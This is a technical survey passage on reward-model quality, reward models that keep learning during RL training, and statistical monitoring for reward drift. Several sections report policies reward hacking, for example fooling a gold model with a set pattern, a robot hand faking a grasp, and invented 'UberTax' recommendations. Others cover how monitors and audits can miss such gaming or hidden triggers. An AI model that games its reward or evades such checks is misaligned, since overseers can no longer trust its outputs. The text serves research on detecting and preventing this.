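To be useful for training, a reward model must rank answers correctly and also improve the policy at a useful speed. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy usually writes.

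Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, and their true values are 0, 0.9 and 1. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the right order. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, swapping the best two. If the policy has one adjustable number per answer, the second model at first raises the true average about 60 times as fast, because it scores the worthless answer far below the other two. With unlimited training, the first model would lead the policy to the best answer and the second to the one worth 0.9, but real training may stop long before then.

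Multiplying the first model's scores by 50 would fix this example. Rescaling helps less when a reward model's scores are well spread overall but bunched on the answers that one policy writes. Razin and colleagues prove that different starting policies can therefore need different reward models, so a ranking of checkpoints found with one policy may not hold for another.

This can't directly explain the story-writing results, because those judges gave a verdict on each pair rather than a score. Raychev and colleagues point out that two judges with the same error rate can make mistakes on different pairs, and that some pairs change the policy more than others. The researchers did not measure how much these differences contributed.

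Accuracy on general benchmarks is a particularly weak guide to how much a policy will improve when trained on a reward model. *RewardBench 2* concludes that a high score on its benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good results with PPO, although the score predicts best-of-n results well. It advises developers to reuse the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model in their own setting rather than just take the finished model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with policy improvement, and that accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set was a much better predictor.

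### When a policy fools the gold model

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports findings that seem at first to contradict the story-writing results. The gold model was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Policies trained on immediate judges all ended up with high scores from those judges but low gold scores. Larger judges delayed the fall in gold scores but did not prevent it. Policies trained on reasoning judges kept improving on gold scores.

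Agreement with the gold model did not predict which judges would lead to policies with high gold scores. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, an immediate judge with 14 billion parameters and a written list of criteria scored 89.7, and a reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters scored 89.3, but only the reasoning judge led to such policies.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that their most successful policy had learned a set pattern that earned high scores from the gold model without doing what the user had asked. The pattern appeared consistently across more than 100 examples, and adding a warning about it to the gold model's instructions did not help. The policy also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with a different model, GPT-4.1, as the judge.

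The successful reasoning judges had learned from the gold model's written reasoning. Reasoning judges trained without it, by reinforcement learning alone, failed in the same way as the immediate judges. The reasoning judges in the story-writing study were also trained by reinforcement learning alone, so the two studies are more consistent than they first appear. In both, the judges that worked most like the gold model did better. These judges may have trained policies to exploit weaknesses that the judges shared with the gold model.

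Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures the gap between a reward model and its labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. They mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold-model experiment counts this kind of deception as success, because the gold score is its only standard. A developer can look for such failures by having people read a sample of answers from every policy, including those with excellent gold scores.

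### The cost of comparing versions

Even small experiments of this kind take a lot of computing. Wolf and colleagues used a policy of only 410 million parameters, but each four-round run took about 35 hours on one A100, a high-end graphics processor, and gold scoring took another 18. Running eight random seeds for a single combination of design choices therefore took about 424 processor-hours.

Reasoning judges take far more compute because they write out their reasoning for each answer they score. Liu and colleagues used 64 A100s for about 120 hours to train one policy, or about 7,680 GPU-hours. At that rate, training policies against seven checkpoints of a judge, with three seeds for each checkpoint, would take about 161,000 GPU-hours.

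Screening checkpoints with best-of-n sampling takes less compute than training a policy against each one. Aouad and colleagues generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. Once the gold model has scored such a set, a developer can test another checkpoint by having it score the same answers and looking up the gold scores of its top choices. But this tests the checkpoint only on answers that the original policy already writes. The best of 8,192 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8, while the first-round policies in the four-round experiment collapsed at about 200. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because reinforcement learning reaches the same gain in score at a much higher KL divergence. A checkpoint that passes this screen still needs to be tested in a full training run before anyone can rely on it.

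Using a smaller policy also saves money, but the evidence is mixed on whether it gives the same result. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. In the story-writing experiments with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the two smallest at about step 460, near the end of the run. A developer who tested that judge with a small policy and stopped at step 300 would have missed the decline that the 8-billion-parameter policy showed after its peak.

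## Reward models that learn alongside the policy

Wolf and colleagues retrained the reward model between policy runs in the four-round experiment. Other systems update it during a run, sometimes at every step, so that it keeps learning from the policy's current answers. To show that the updates help, researchers usually compare a run with updates to one with a frozen reward model.

### PRIME's reward for every token

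Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths and programming problems. A program called a verifier checks each final answer, but a single verdict on a long answer doesn't show which steps helped. Their method, PRIME, therefore trains a second language model, π_φ, to provide a reward for every token. The reward for a whole answer y is

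r(y) = β log [ π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model and β is 0.05. CREAM used a similar implicit reward, but in PRIME π_φ is separate from the policy. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token:

r(y_t) = β log [ π_φ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t) ]

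Here y_<t is the answer so far. If π_φ gives the next token a probability of 0.4 and π_ref gives it 0.2, the token's reward is 0.05 × log 2, or 0.035.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove that the running total of these rewards behaves like a critic's value. Suppose the reference model finishes a partial answer, y_≤t, in every possible way. Then

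E[ π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) ] = π_φ(y_≤t) / π_ref(y_≤t)

because the probabilities that π_φ gives to all the possible endings add up to 1. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

total so far = β log E[ exp( r(y) / β ) ]

The right-hand side lies between the average and the highest final reward. Each token's reward is the change in this value. But the endings come from the reference model, so the total may not match the current policy's chance of success.

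At each training step, the policy writes four answers to each of 256 problems. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy, then updates π_φ on the rest:

loss = −l log σ(r(y)) − (1 − l) log( 1 − σ(r(y)) )

For a maths problem, l is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. At first π_φ is identical to π_ref, so every reward is 0 and the predicted chance of success is 50%. To predict 80% for a 500-token answer, π_φ has to make each token about 6% more likely than π_ref does.

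### PRIME with and without updates

Cui and colleagues first trained a reward model on 500,000 answers from other language models. They then ran PRIME twice with this model, once keeping it frozen and once updating it. In a third run, they updated a reward model that began as a copy of the policy's starting model. Throughout each run, they measured how often the reward model scored a correct answer higher than the incorrect answer paired with it.

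The frozen model's accuracy started high and gradually fell, while the accuracy of both updated models rose. The updated models also produced better policies, and the one that started as a copy of the policy did best.

The frozen model's weights never changed, so its decline must have come from changes in the answers. It's harder to say how much the updates helped, because each reward model scored answers from a different policy. Having the frozen model score the answers from the updated run would remove that difference.

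Without updates, the third run's reward model would have given every token a reward of 0, which would amount to training on outcomes alone. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for training on outcomes alone. Unless that gain was due to chance, it came from what the reward model learned during the run.

The accuracy curves measure how well the reward model scores whole answers, but PRIME also rewards individual tokens. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that summing imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors and lets a policy exploit steps whose rewards are too high. A reward model could rank whole answers well and still have this weakness.

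### Adapting without new labels

Many tasks have no verifier, and asking people to label new answers throughout a run is often impractical. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) adapts the reward model without new labels. After each epoch of PPO, its method, DIAL, updates the reward model on the original labelled preferences and on unlabelled answers from the latest policy. An extra output learns to tell the labelled answers from the new ones using the network's internal features. The rest of the network learns to make the two groups' features indistinguishable, while the usual preference loss keeps good and bad labelled answers apart. If this works, the features that separate good labelled answers from bad ones will do the same for new answers.

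Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on potentially harmful questions, where the policy should answer some and refuse others. The true reward was how often it made the right choice. Over three seeds, policies trained with DIAL improved faster than those trained with a fixed reward model and did better on a held-out evaluation set. The updates never used the true reward, so it provides an independent test. The results show that the adapted reward model was more useful for training, but not which of its judgements had changed.

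They warn that the features can also align in the wrong way. Suppose a policy has learned to write long, confident but wrong answers. If DIAL matches these with the good answers from the old data, it will reward the mistake, and accuracy on the old preferences won't necessarily fall.

### Rewarding evidence from long documents

In *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), Guan, Li and colleagues train a policy to quote evidence from a long document before answering a question about it. Their method, EAPO, uses a reward model to score the evidence from 1 to 5. Every 20 steps, they train the reward model on recent cases where it gave a high score and the answer was correct, or a low score and the answer was wrong.

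This filter removes many of the reward model's mistakes from its training data, but it doesn't supply the correct scores. It also keeps cases where irrelevant evidence got a high score and the policy guessed the answer correctly, even though EAPO is meant to discourage such guesses.

Guan and colleagues tested the reward model on questions with reference evidence, which a stronger model had extracted after being given the correct answer. The reward model had to pick, from six samples, the one whose evidence overlapped most with the reference. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.0% over 60 steps, compared with 17% for guessing. The policy's results levelled off after step 50 when the reward model was frozen, but kept improving when it was updated.

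Three people also judged evidence from 100 questions without knowing which model had produced it. They found that EAPO's evidence fully supported the answer 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.6% for a policy trained without an evidence reward. This comparison supports rewarding evidence but doesn't test whether updating the reward model helped.

### A reward model that learns partly from its own votes

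Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, train a reward model to judge each step of a long task, such as operating a computer. It votes three times on every step, with +1 for progress and −1 for an error or no progress. The quality of the step is

R = O + λ × (average vote)

where O is +1 if the whole run succeeded and −1 if it failed, and λ is normally 1. R is the policy's reward for the step. It also trains the reward model, because each vote S earns R × S.

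Suppose a run fails and the votes on one step are +1, +1 and −1. The average vote is 0.33, so R is −0.67. Each positive vote gets a reward of −0.67 and the negative vote gets 0.67, so training reinforces the negative vote, which matches the outcome. If λ were 4, R would be 0.33 and training would reinforce the majority vote instead. The majority may be right, since a failed run can include good steps. Training compares the votes on a step with one another, so if all three are the same, they get the same reward and a shared mistake isn't corrected.

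Wang and colleagues varied λ while training the reward model on a text-based game. Raising it from 1 to 4 increased accuracy on individual steps from 55.5% to 57.4% but lowered accuracy at predicting outcomes from 62.4% to 60.2%, so measuring only one of the two accuracies would have given the wrong impression of the change.

In the main experiment on the same game, updating the reward model raised its step accuracy from 47.0% to 52.4% and its outcome accuracy from 59.6% to 61.1%. The policy succeeded on 55.6% of tasks, compared with 51.1% when the reward model was frozen. A stronger model supplied the step labels by majority vote. The frozen model's accuracy was the same before and after policy training, which suggests that the test data were fixed.

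Large gains in the reward model didn't always help the policy much. In programming tasks, the reward model wrote tests for the policy's code. On one benchmark, updating the reward model raised the share of valid tests from 27.8% to 73.3%, but the policy's accuracy rose only from 38.8% to 40.0%.

### EvoRS and its hidden audits

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains policies for creative tasks such as writing and roleplay, keeping the judge's weights fixed but changing the scoring rules it applies. Every five steps, another language model examines recent answers and their scores and can propose new rules, such as a penalty for invented statistics. EvoRS scores the same answers under the current and proposed rules. It adopts a change only if the new rules correct the fault they target, leave the scores of sound answers mostly unchanged and still give different scores to answers to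 the same prompt.

Li and colleagues measured validity, coverage and informativeness as the policy changed. Validity means that high scores go to the intended behaviour, and to check it they counted answers that used known shortcuts. To check coverage, they counted serious failures that the rules might miss, such as unfilled placeholders. Informativeness means that the scores distinguish between answers to the same prompt.

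| Writing policy | Answers with shortcuts | Answers with serious failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 27.8% |
| Trained with fixed rules | 13.8% | 21.8% |
| Trained with EvoRS | 6.5% | 19.9% |

The researchers defined the categories from the untrained model's answers and hid them from the designer. An automated auditor then applied them without being told which method had produced each answer. On 60 outputs, two auditing models agreed with the majority of human labellers 90.0% and 88.3% of the time. But the categories stayed fixed, so the audit could miss a new kind of shortcut that appeared late in training.

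To assess informativeness, Li and colleagues also compared the scores with blind preference rankings, because a wide spread of scores can be misleading. In roleplay, a competing method, RLER, had about twice the score variance of EvoRS, but its policy scored 59.6 for quality, compared with 65.7 for EvoRS.

They also trained a policy from the start on the final version of the rules. That policy scored 60.6 on roleplay, slightly below the untrained model's 60.9. Evidently, rules that suit a policy late in training can be poor for training it early on.

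### Comparing the evidence

| System | Source of correction during training | Main test of the updates | Test data | Same signal in training and test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | Verified outcomes | Ranking correct answers above wrong ones | On-policy | Yes |
| DIAL | Original preferences, no new labels | The policy's true reward | On-policy | No |
| EAPO | Correctness of answers, as a filter | Choosing the best evidence | Fixed questions | No |
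| RLAnything | Verified outcomes, mixed with its own votes | Accuracy on steps and outcomes | Apparently fixed | For outcomes only |
| EvoRS | A designer model's review of recent answers | Hidden audits and blind preference rankings | On-policy | No |

The last column matters because a test that uses the same labels as training also contains their errors. PRIME scores each batch before training on it, so accuracy computed from those scores can't come from memorising the answers. But if the verifier accepts a lucky guess, the reward model learns to reward guesses, and this shows up as an improvement on the test.

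Suppose a reward model judges 100 answers early and late in training, and the developer wants it to accept only answers with sound reasoning.

| Type of answer | Number | Accepted early | Accepted late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, correct answer | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Lucky guess, correct answer | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong answer | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy according to the verifier | | 80% | 90% |
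| Accuracy according to the developer | | 90% | 80% |

Testing on new problems would not help if the same verifier labelled them. This circularity is harmless if the developer cares only about final answers and the verifier checks them correctly, because the labels then measure what the developer wants. It is worse when a reward model supplies its own labels because, in the extreme case, a model tested against its own earlier votes would score 100% if it never changed them.

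### Other seeds and old answers

Few of these comparisons include a seed baseline. DIAL's curves cover three seeds, but they show the policy's reward rather than how much the reward models differed. Li and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling the test prompts, which does not capture variation between training runs. A proper baseline would repeat the whole run with different seeds, because each reward model influences the answers it later learns from.

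An overall gain can also hide losses. EAPO's rise from 69% to 74% could mean that 5% of choices improved and none got worse, or that 15% improved and 10% got worse. Reporting the shares that improved and got worse would show whether the reward model had lost good judgements while learning new ones. Even if only 5% got worse and 10% improved, confirming the gain would take about 460 questions.

On-policy tests are particularly likely to miss a reward model's loss of accuracy on older answers. PRIME trains only on the latest answers, so once the policy stops making a mistake, the reward model is no longer trained on examples of it. Training on other answers can then raise the score for that mistake as a side effect (churn), and the policy may return to it. Suppose the reward model gets 75% of pairs of current answers right at both step 100 and step 200, but at step 200 it gets only 60% of the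 step-100 pairs right. On-policy accuracy would look flat, and only scoring the old pairs again would reveal the loss.

Some designs offer partial protection. DIAL includes the original preferences in every update, and EvoRS checks sound answers, though only recent ones, before changing its rules. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a method that learns from expert demonstrations. Each update trains the reward model to distinguish the demonstrations from the behaviour of all past policies, so mistakes that the current policy no longer makes stay in the training data.

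## Telling refinement from a changed objective

A reward model can pass one test and fail another at the same checkpoint. For example, its accuracy may hold on old answers but fall on new ones. Most of these mixed results have both a harmless explanation and a worrying one, and a further measurement can often distinguish between them.

### Reading the measurements together

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | Measurement that helps decide |
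|---|---|---|---|
| Scores move, order holds | A harmless offset or change of scale | Larger scores have weakened the KL penalty, or costs now look lower than they are | Calibration against labels, or measured costs |
| Order moves, human agreement rises | Refinement | The test pairs leaked into training | Fresh labels on the current policy's answers |
| Order moves, human agreement falls | The raters or their instructions changed | Objective change | Current raters relabel old pairs |
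| Accuracy holds on a fixed set, falls on-policy | Better answers are harder to tell apart | The policy has found answers that the model overrates | Accuracy on new pairs with a clear human preference |
| Representations move, outputs don't | The features rotated and the output weights followed | The model now differs on answers outside the anchor set | Both versions score new kinds of answer |
| A critic's values move, its implied reward doesn't | The policy changed | The critic has an error that cancels between states | Monte Carlo returns |
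| Average reward rises, outside results fall | The outside evaluation is too small | The policy is exploiting the reward model | A larger evaluation, and people reading the answers |

*J-Zero* (2026), which retrains a judge alongside the policy, is an example of the second pattern. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. Most of the gain was in chat, and accuracy fell slightly on easy pairs. This looks like refinement, but RM-Bench doesn't contain answers from the newest policy, which the judge is meant to supervise.

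A change in representations can be an early warning. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of reward hacking often appeared in a language model's activations before they appeared in its final output. That result comes from a single benchmark and concerns models that write answers rather than score them, so a shift in a reward model's features is only a reason to investigate.

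Reward often rises while accuracy falls. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that rewards from two existing kinds of step-by-step reward model rose quickly as accuracy fell, because the policies had learned to produce repetitive output. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and advises first checking the policy's behaviour and each part of the reward. The outside result needs checking too, since the ranking from one of Verma's evaluations changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500.

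### A crossed comparison

Testing every version of a reward model on every round's answers also works for average reward, and it needs no labels. The reward models from two checkpoints each score the policy's answers from both checkpoints, using the same prompts.

| | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward model | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| New reward model | 1.3 | 2.2 |

A training chart would show a rise from 1.0 to 2.2, a total of 1.2. The old model scores the new answers 0.6 higher than the old ones, so 0.6 comes from the answers. The new model scores the old answers 0.3 higher than the old model does, so 0.3 comes from the model. The remaining 0.3 is the interaction, which appears only when both change:

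2.2 − 1.6 − 1.3 + 1.0 = 0.3

This method is the Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition, which economists use to study wage gaps. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives this three-part form. Other forms add the interaction to one of the other two parts, so the result depends on which is changed first. Changing the answers first gives 0.6 to the answers and 0.6 to the model, while changing the model first gives 0.9 to the answers and 0.3 to the model. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares this to crediting the pleasure of instant coffee to either the powder or the water, depending on which went into the cup last.

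The interaction deserves the closest inspection because it shows that the new reward model raises scores more for the new policy's answers (by 0.6) than for old answers (by 0.3). If the policy has found a loophole and the retrained reward model has learned to score it highly, the effect will appear in the interaction. The 0.3 increase on old answers may be only a harmless offset, which cancels in the interaction even if it differs between prompts.

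A change of scale could also produce the interaction. If every new score were 1.5 times the old score, minus 0.2, the four averages would be exactly those in the table. To test this, the developer can check whether the gaps among old answers have also grown by half.

If they haven't, the new answers may have real merits that the old model couldn't detect, and people can judge whether those merits exist. The old model scores the new answers 0.6 higher, which implies that people would prefer them about 65% of the time if every pair had that gap. The new model's gap of 0.9 implies 71%. Telling these two rates apart reliably would take about 400 human comparisons.

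*JET* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a known true reward. A judge with fixed rules and a judge that had evolved during development scored the same runs from two agent programs, one developed under each judge. On partly completed tasks, the evolved judge's error was lower than the fixed judge's by 23.4% on runs from the program it had guided and by 24.7% on runs from the other. If it had simply come to overrate the program it had guided, we would expect a much smaller improvement on that program's runs. The fixed judge was still more accurate on complete failures.

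### Classifying the steps between checkpoints

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, June 2026) classified changes during training by whether the learned reward and an outside judge's rating rose or fell. Two outside judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated helpfulness from 1 to 10. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One reward model scored all the answers, so the study covers changes in the answers but not drift in the reward model.

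The data had 61 rows of checkpoint averages, which gave 31 transitions from one checkpoint to the next. Matching answers to the same prompt gave 1,920 row-level transitions.

| Category | Learned reward | Main judge | Checkpoint transitions | Row-level transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | Up | Up | 7 | 100 (5.2%) |
| Reward hacking | Up | Down | 4 | 127 (6.6%) |
| Optimisation collapse | Down | Down | 5 | 99 (5.2%) |
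| Proxy under-alignment | Down | Up | 6 | 122 (6.4%) |
| Conservative stagnation | Same | Same | 0 | 748 (39.0%) |
| Mixed or ambiguous | Only one of the two changed | | 9 | 724 (37.7%) |

A further label, "evaluator gaming", marks transitions where the two judges moved in opposite directions. It can apply alongside any category in which the main judge moved. The judges moved in opposite directions in 14 of the 31 checkpoint transitions (45%) but only 75 of the 1,920 row-level ones (3.9%).

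In 16 checkpoint transitions, some prompts showed reward hacking even though the averages fell into another category. In one case, the policy went from recommending real tax software to inventing "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The learned reward rose, while the judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4. Reward hacking was most common in PPO runs with no KL penalty, at 14.5% of row-level transitions.

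The high rate of disagreement between checkpoint averages is mostly due to the threshold, because Abahana counted almost any change. With a minimum change of 0.1, the 14 disagreements fall to 1, while the row-level count stays at 75. In 4 of the 14, the average learned reward hadn't changed, so the answers were probably identical and the judges' scores varied on the same text.

Noise may explain some of the row-level results as well. The learned reward and the main judge's score both changed in 448 cases, and in 249 of those (56%) they changed in opposite directions. Unrelated scores would do so about half the time. Either the reward model was a poor measure of the judge's criteria, or many of the changes were noise. Each judge scored each answer only once, so the data can't separate these explanations.

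Using more judges helps if they agree on the ranking. Li and colleagues had three outside models judge their final policies without seeing the training rewards. The judges gave different scores, but all three ranked the EvoRS policy first.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent checks. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of checks, which brings the total risk back to about 5%. But it also raises the detection threshold from 2.0 to 3.0 standard errors, so the test misses more real changes.

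Fixed thresholds can cause many false alarms. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) sets its alarm at the 90th percentile of anomaly scores from training data, so one in ten normal scores will exceed it if their distribution stays the same. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. A popular measure that compares histograms, used with its standard threshold, gave an alarm on 29 of the 30 days with 100 samples a day, and on none with 300. A test based on the maximum mean discrepancy gave very few false alarms but missed nearly all the drift that Singh added.

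### How CUSUM adds up small changes

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart combines evidence from successive checks. Suppose a reward model normally agrees with people on 75% of pairs, and a developer labels 780 new pairs at each checkpoint, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. Let z be the fall in agreement below 75%, measured in standard errors. The running total is

S ← max( 0, S + z − k )

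and the alarm sounds when S passes a threshold h. Subtracting k pulls the total back towards zero when nothing has changed. The best k is half the size of the fall the developer wants to catch. For a fall of one standard error, k is 0.5, and the tables in Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, give an h of 4.1 for an average of 370 checks between false alarms.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
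|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in agreement (z) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Running total (S) | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

The alarm sounds at checkpoint 6. Testing each checkpoint separately would require a threshold of 2.8 for the same false-alarm rate, and none of these falls reaches it. On average, CUSUM takes eight or nine checks to detect a lasting fall of one standard error, while separate tests take about 27.

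*Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) explains that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with h, while the delay grows only linearly. In the example, raising h from 3.5 to 5.1 increases the average gap between false alarms from 200 checks to 1,000 and adds about three checks to the delay. Even a small added delay can matter. In *KAISEN* (2026), which monitors models that predict medical risks, doubling the threshold cut false alarms more than fivefold. But a faulty model scored about 3,400 patients before the alarm, up from about 1,800, and detections fell from 41 of 48 runs to 38.

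CUSUM's false-alarm rate is calculated assuming the checks are independent. Successive checkpoints are correlated because they share most of their training, and reusing the same labelled pairs adds to the correlation. Bourazas shows that with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring checks, a chart designed to average 200 checks between false alarms averages only 38. The usual remedy is to model the correlation first and apply CUSUM to the residuals.

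Retraining can also hide a change. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) describes classifiers that adapt to a change before the alarm sounds. If agreement falls by one standard error for four checks and then recovers, the total rises by only about 2, short of the 4.1 needed to trigger the alarm. Testing a frozen copy of the reward model on the same new answers avoids this, because the copy can't adapt and its errors persist.

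CUSUM can also monitor calibration one label at a time. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) does this for an image classifier, using only the classifier's predictions and the true labels. Each label adds to a running sum the logarithm of a ratio, which is the label's probability under a chosen kind of miscalibration divided by its probability according to the classifier.

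Suppose a reward model predicts that people will agree with it 90% of the time. If its scores have doubled, the correct figure is 75%. To test for this, a running total adds log(0.75 / 0.90), or −0.18, for each agreement and log(0.25 / 0.10), or 0.92, for each disagreement. The total tends to fall if people agree 90% of the time and rise if they agree 75% of the time.

A CUSUM chart that runs for long enough will eventually give a false alarm. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) limits this risk over the whole run by treating the test as a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit and bets that scores from two versions of a model differ. If the scores don't differ, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. If they do, and each batch multiplies the bettor's money by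 1.5, the total passes 20 units on the eighth batch.

The developer can also set a tolerance, so that small changes don't count. In tests on toxicity, the method detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, with a false alarm rate below 5%. Richter and colleagues warn that the method isn't designed to find rare, isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

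### A monitoring routine

It makes sense to run the measurements that need few resources first and use their results to decide when to run the more demanding ones. The thresholds below are starting points for a reward model.

| Step | When | Rough cost | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score 1,000 anchors and compare the order with earlier versions | Every checkpoint | Minutes of computing | Agreement is lower than between two random seeds |
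| 2. Run the crossed comparison on 1,000 prompts | Every checkpoint | 1,000 new answers and up to 4,000 scores | The interaction exceeds 3 standard errors after correcting for scale |
| 3. Label 780 pairs of current answers and score them with the old and new versions | Every fifth checkpoint, and after an alarm | About 26 hours of work at two minutes a pair | CUSUM on scheduled checks passes 4.1 |
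| 4. Read the 50 highest-scoring answers | With step 3 | An hour or two | The same trick appears repeatedly |
| 5. Train policies on the old and new versions | Before relying on a new version | Tens to thousands of GPU-hours per policy | The new version's policies are worse by more than seeds vary |

For a critic, Monte Carlo returns replace the labels in step 3. For a cost critic, measured costs replace them, with separate results for the most dangerous states. Comparing representations is most useful after an alarm, to find out where the change happened.

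An alarm in either of the first two steps shows only that something has changed, so it is a reason to collect labels, not to stop training. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a warning system should ignore changes that don't make a model worse, and therefore monitors errors instead of inputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) triggers an alarm only when the average error exceeds its original level by a set tolerance. For the same reason, the CUSUM in step 3 tracks agreement with people, because a CUSUM on raw scores would also trigger an alarm for refinement.

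Before using the routine, a developer should run the first three steps on checkpoints where the objective is known to be sound and count the false alarms. If step 1 raises an alarm at half of these checkpoints, people will soon ignore it.

### Why an outside standard is needed

Kendall's tau, the EPIC distance, CKA and the size of every net movement stay the same when the old and new checkpoints are swapped. But if the real change was refinement, the reverse change makes the reward model worse. A developer who has every checkpoint but no labels, returns or trained policies therefore can't use these measurements to tell the two directions apart, however much data they collect.

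Human labels can help distinguish refinement from a changed objective, but only for the answers people have judged. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that if two objectives lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation, no test confined to those situations can tell which one a policy has. The same limit applies to a reward model's scores. More tests rule out more possibilities, but a finite number can't rule out all of them without some assumption about how the model behaves in untested cases. The labels or gold model used as the standard can also be wrong, since raters change and policies can exploit a gold model's errors.

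*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) argues that a test only has to check that the best policies for the learned reward are also best for the true one, and doesn't have to identify the whole objective.

In the corridor, suppose a learned reward gives b for entering the bottom square, t for leaving by the top, and nothing for other moves. The true values are b = 1 and t = 0. Always going down is the only best policy exactly when b is above 0 and 0.81b is above t. It is still the only best policy with b = 2 and t = 1, although both values are wrong. With b = 1 and t = 0.9 it is not, because leaving by the top from square 1 earns 0.9 and going down earns 0.81.

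Brown and colleagues generalise this to any reward that is a weighted sum of known features. In a simulated driving task, one test of six questions classified every reward function correctly when a program with a known reward stood in for the person. An early trial with human preferences reached 72% accuracy. The proofs also assume that the agent always acts optimally for its reward. A language model's reward model fits these conditions poorly, because its features change during training and the policy usually stops well short of the optimum.

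Comparing the answers that the old and new reward models score highest can help a developer decide what to label. Suppose a developer samples 16 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the two models choose different best answers for 120 of the prompts. A system that always returns the highest-scoring of the 16 would change its answer only on those 120 prompts, so people only need to compare those 120 pairs of answers. If they prefer the new model's choice in 78 of the pairs, or 65%, the change was probably refinement for that system.

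The other 880 prompts can't show which version is better, because both versions chose the same answer to each. Some of those shared answers may be bad, so the developer has to label some of them as well to find out whether the new version is good enough to use. If a policy will be trained against the reward model, the developer also has to label answers from outside the 16.
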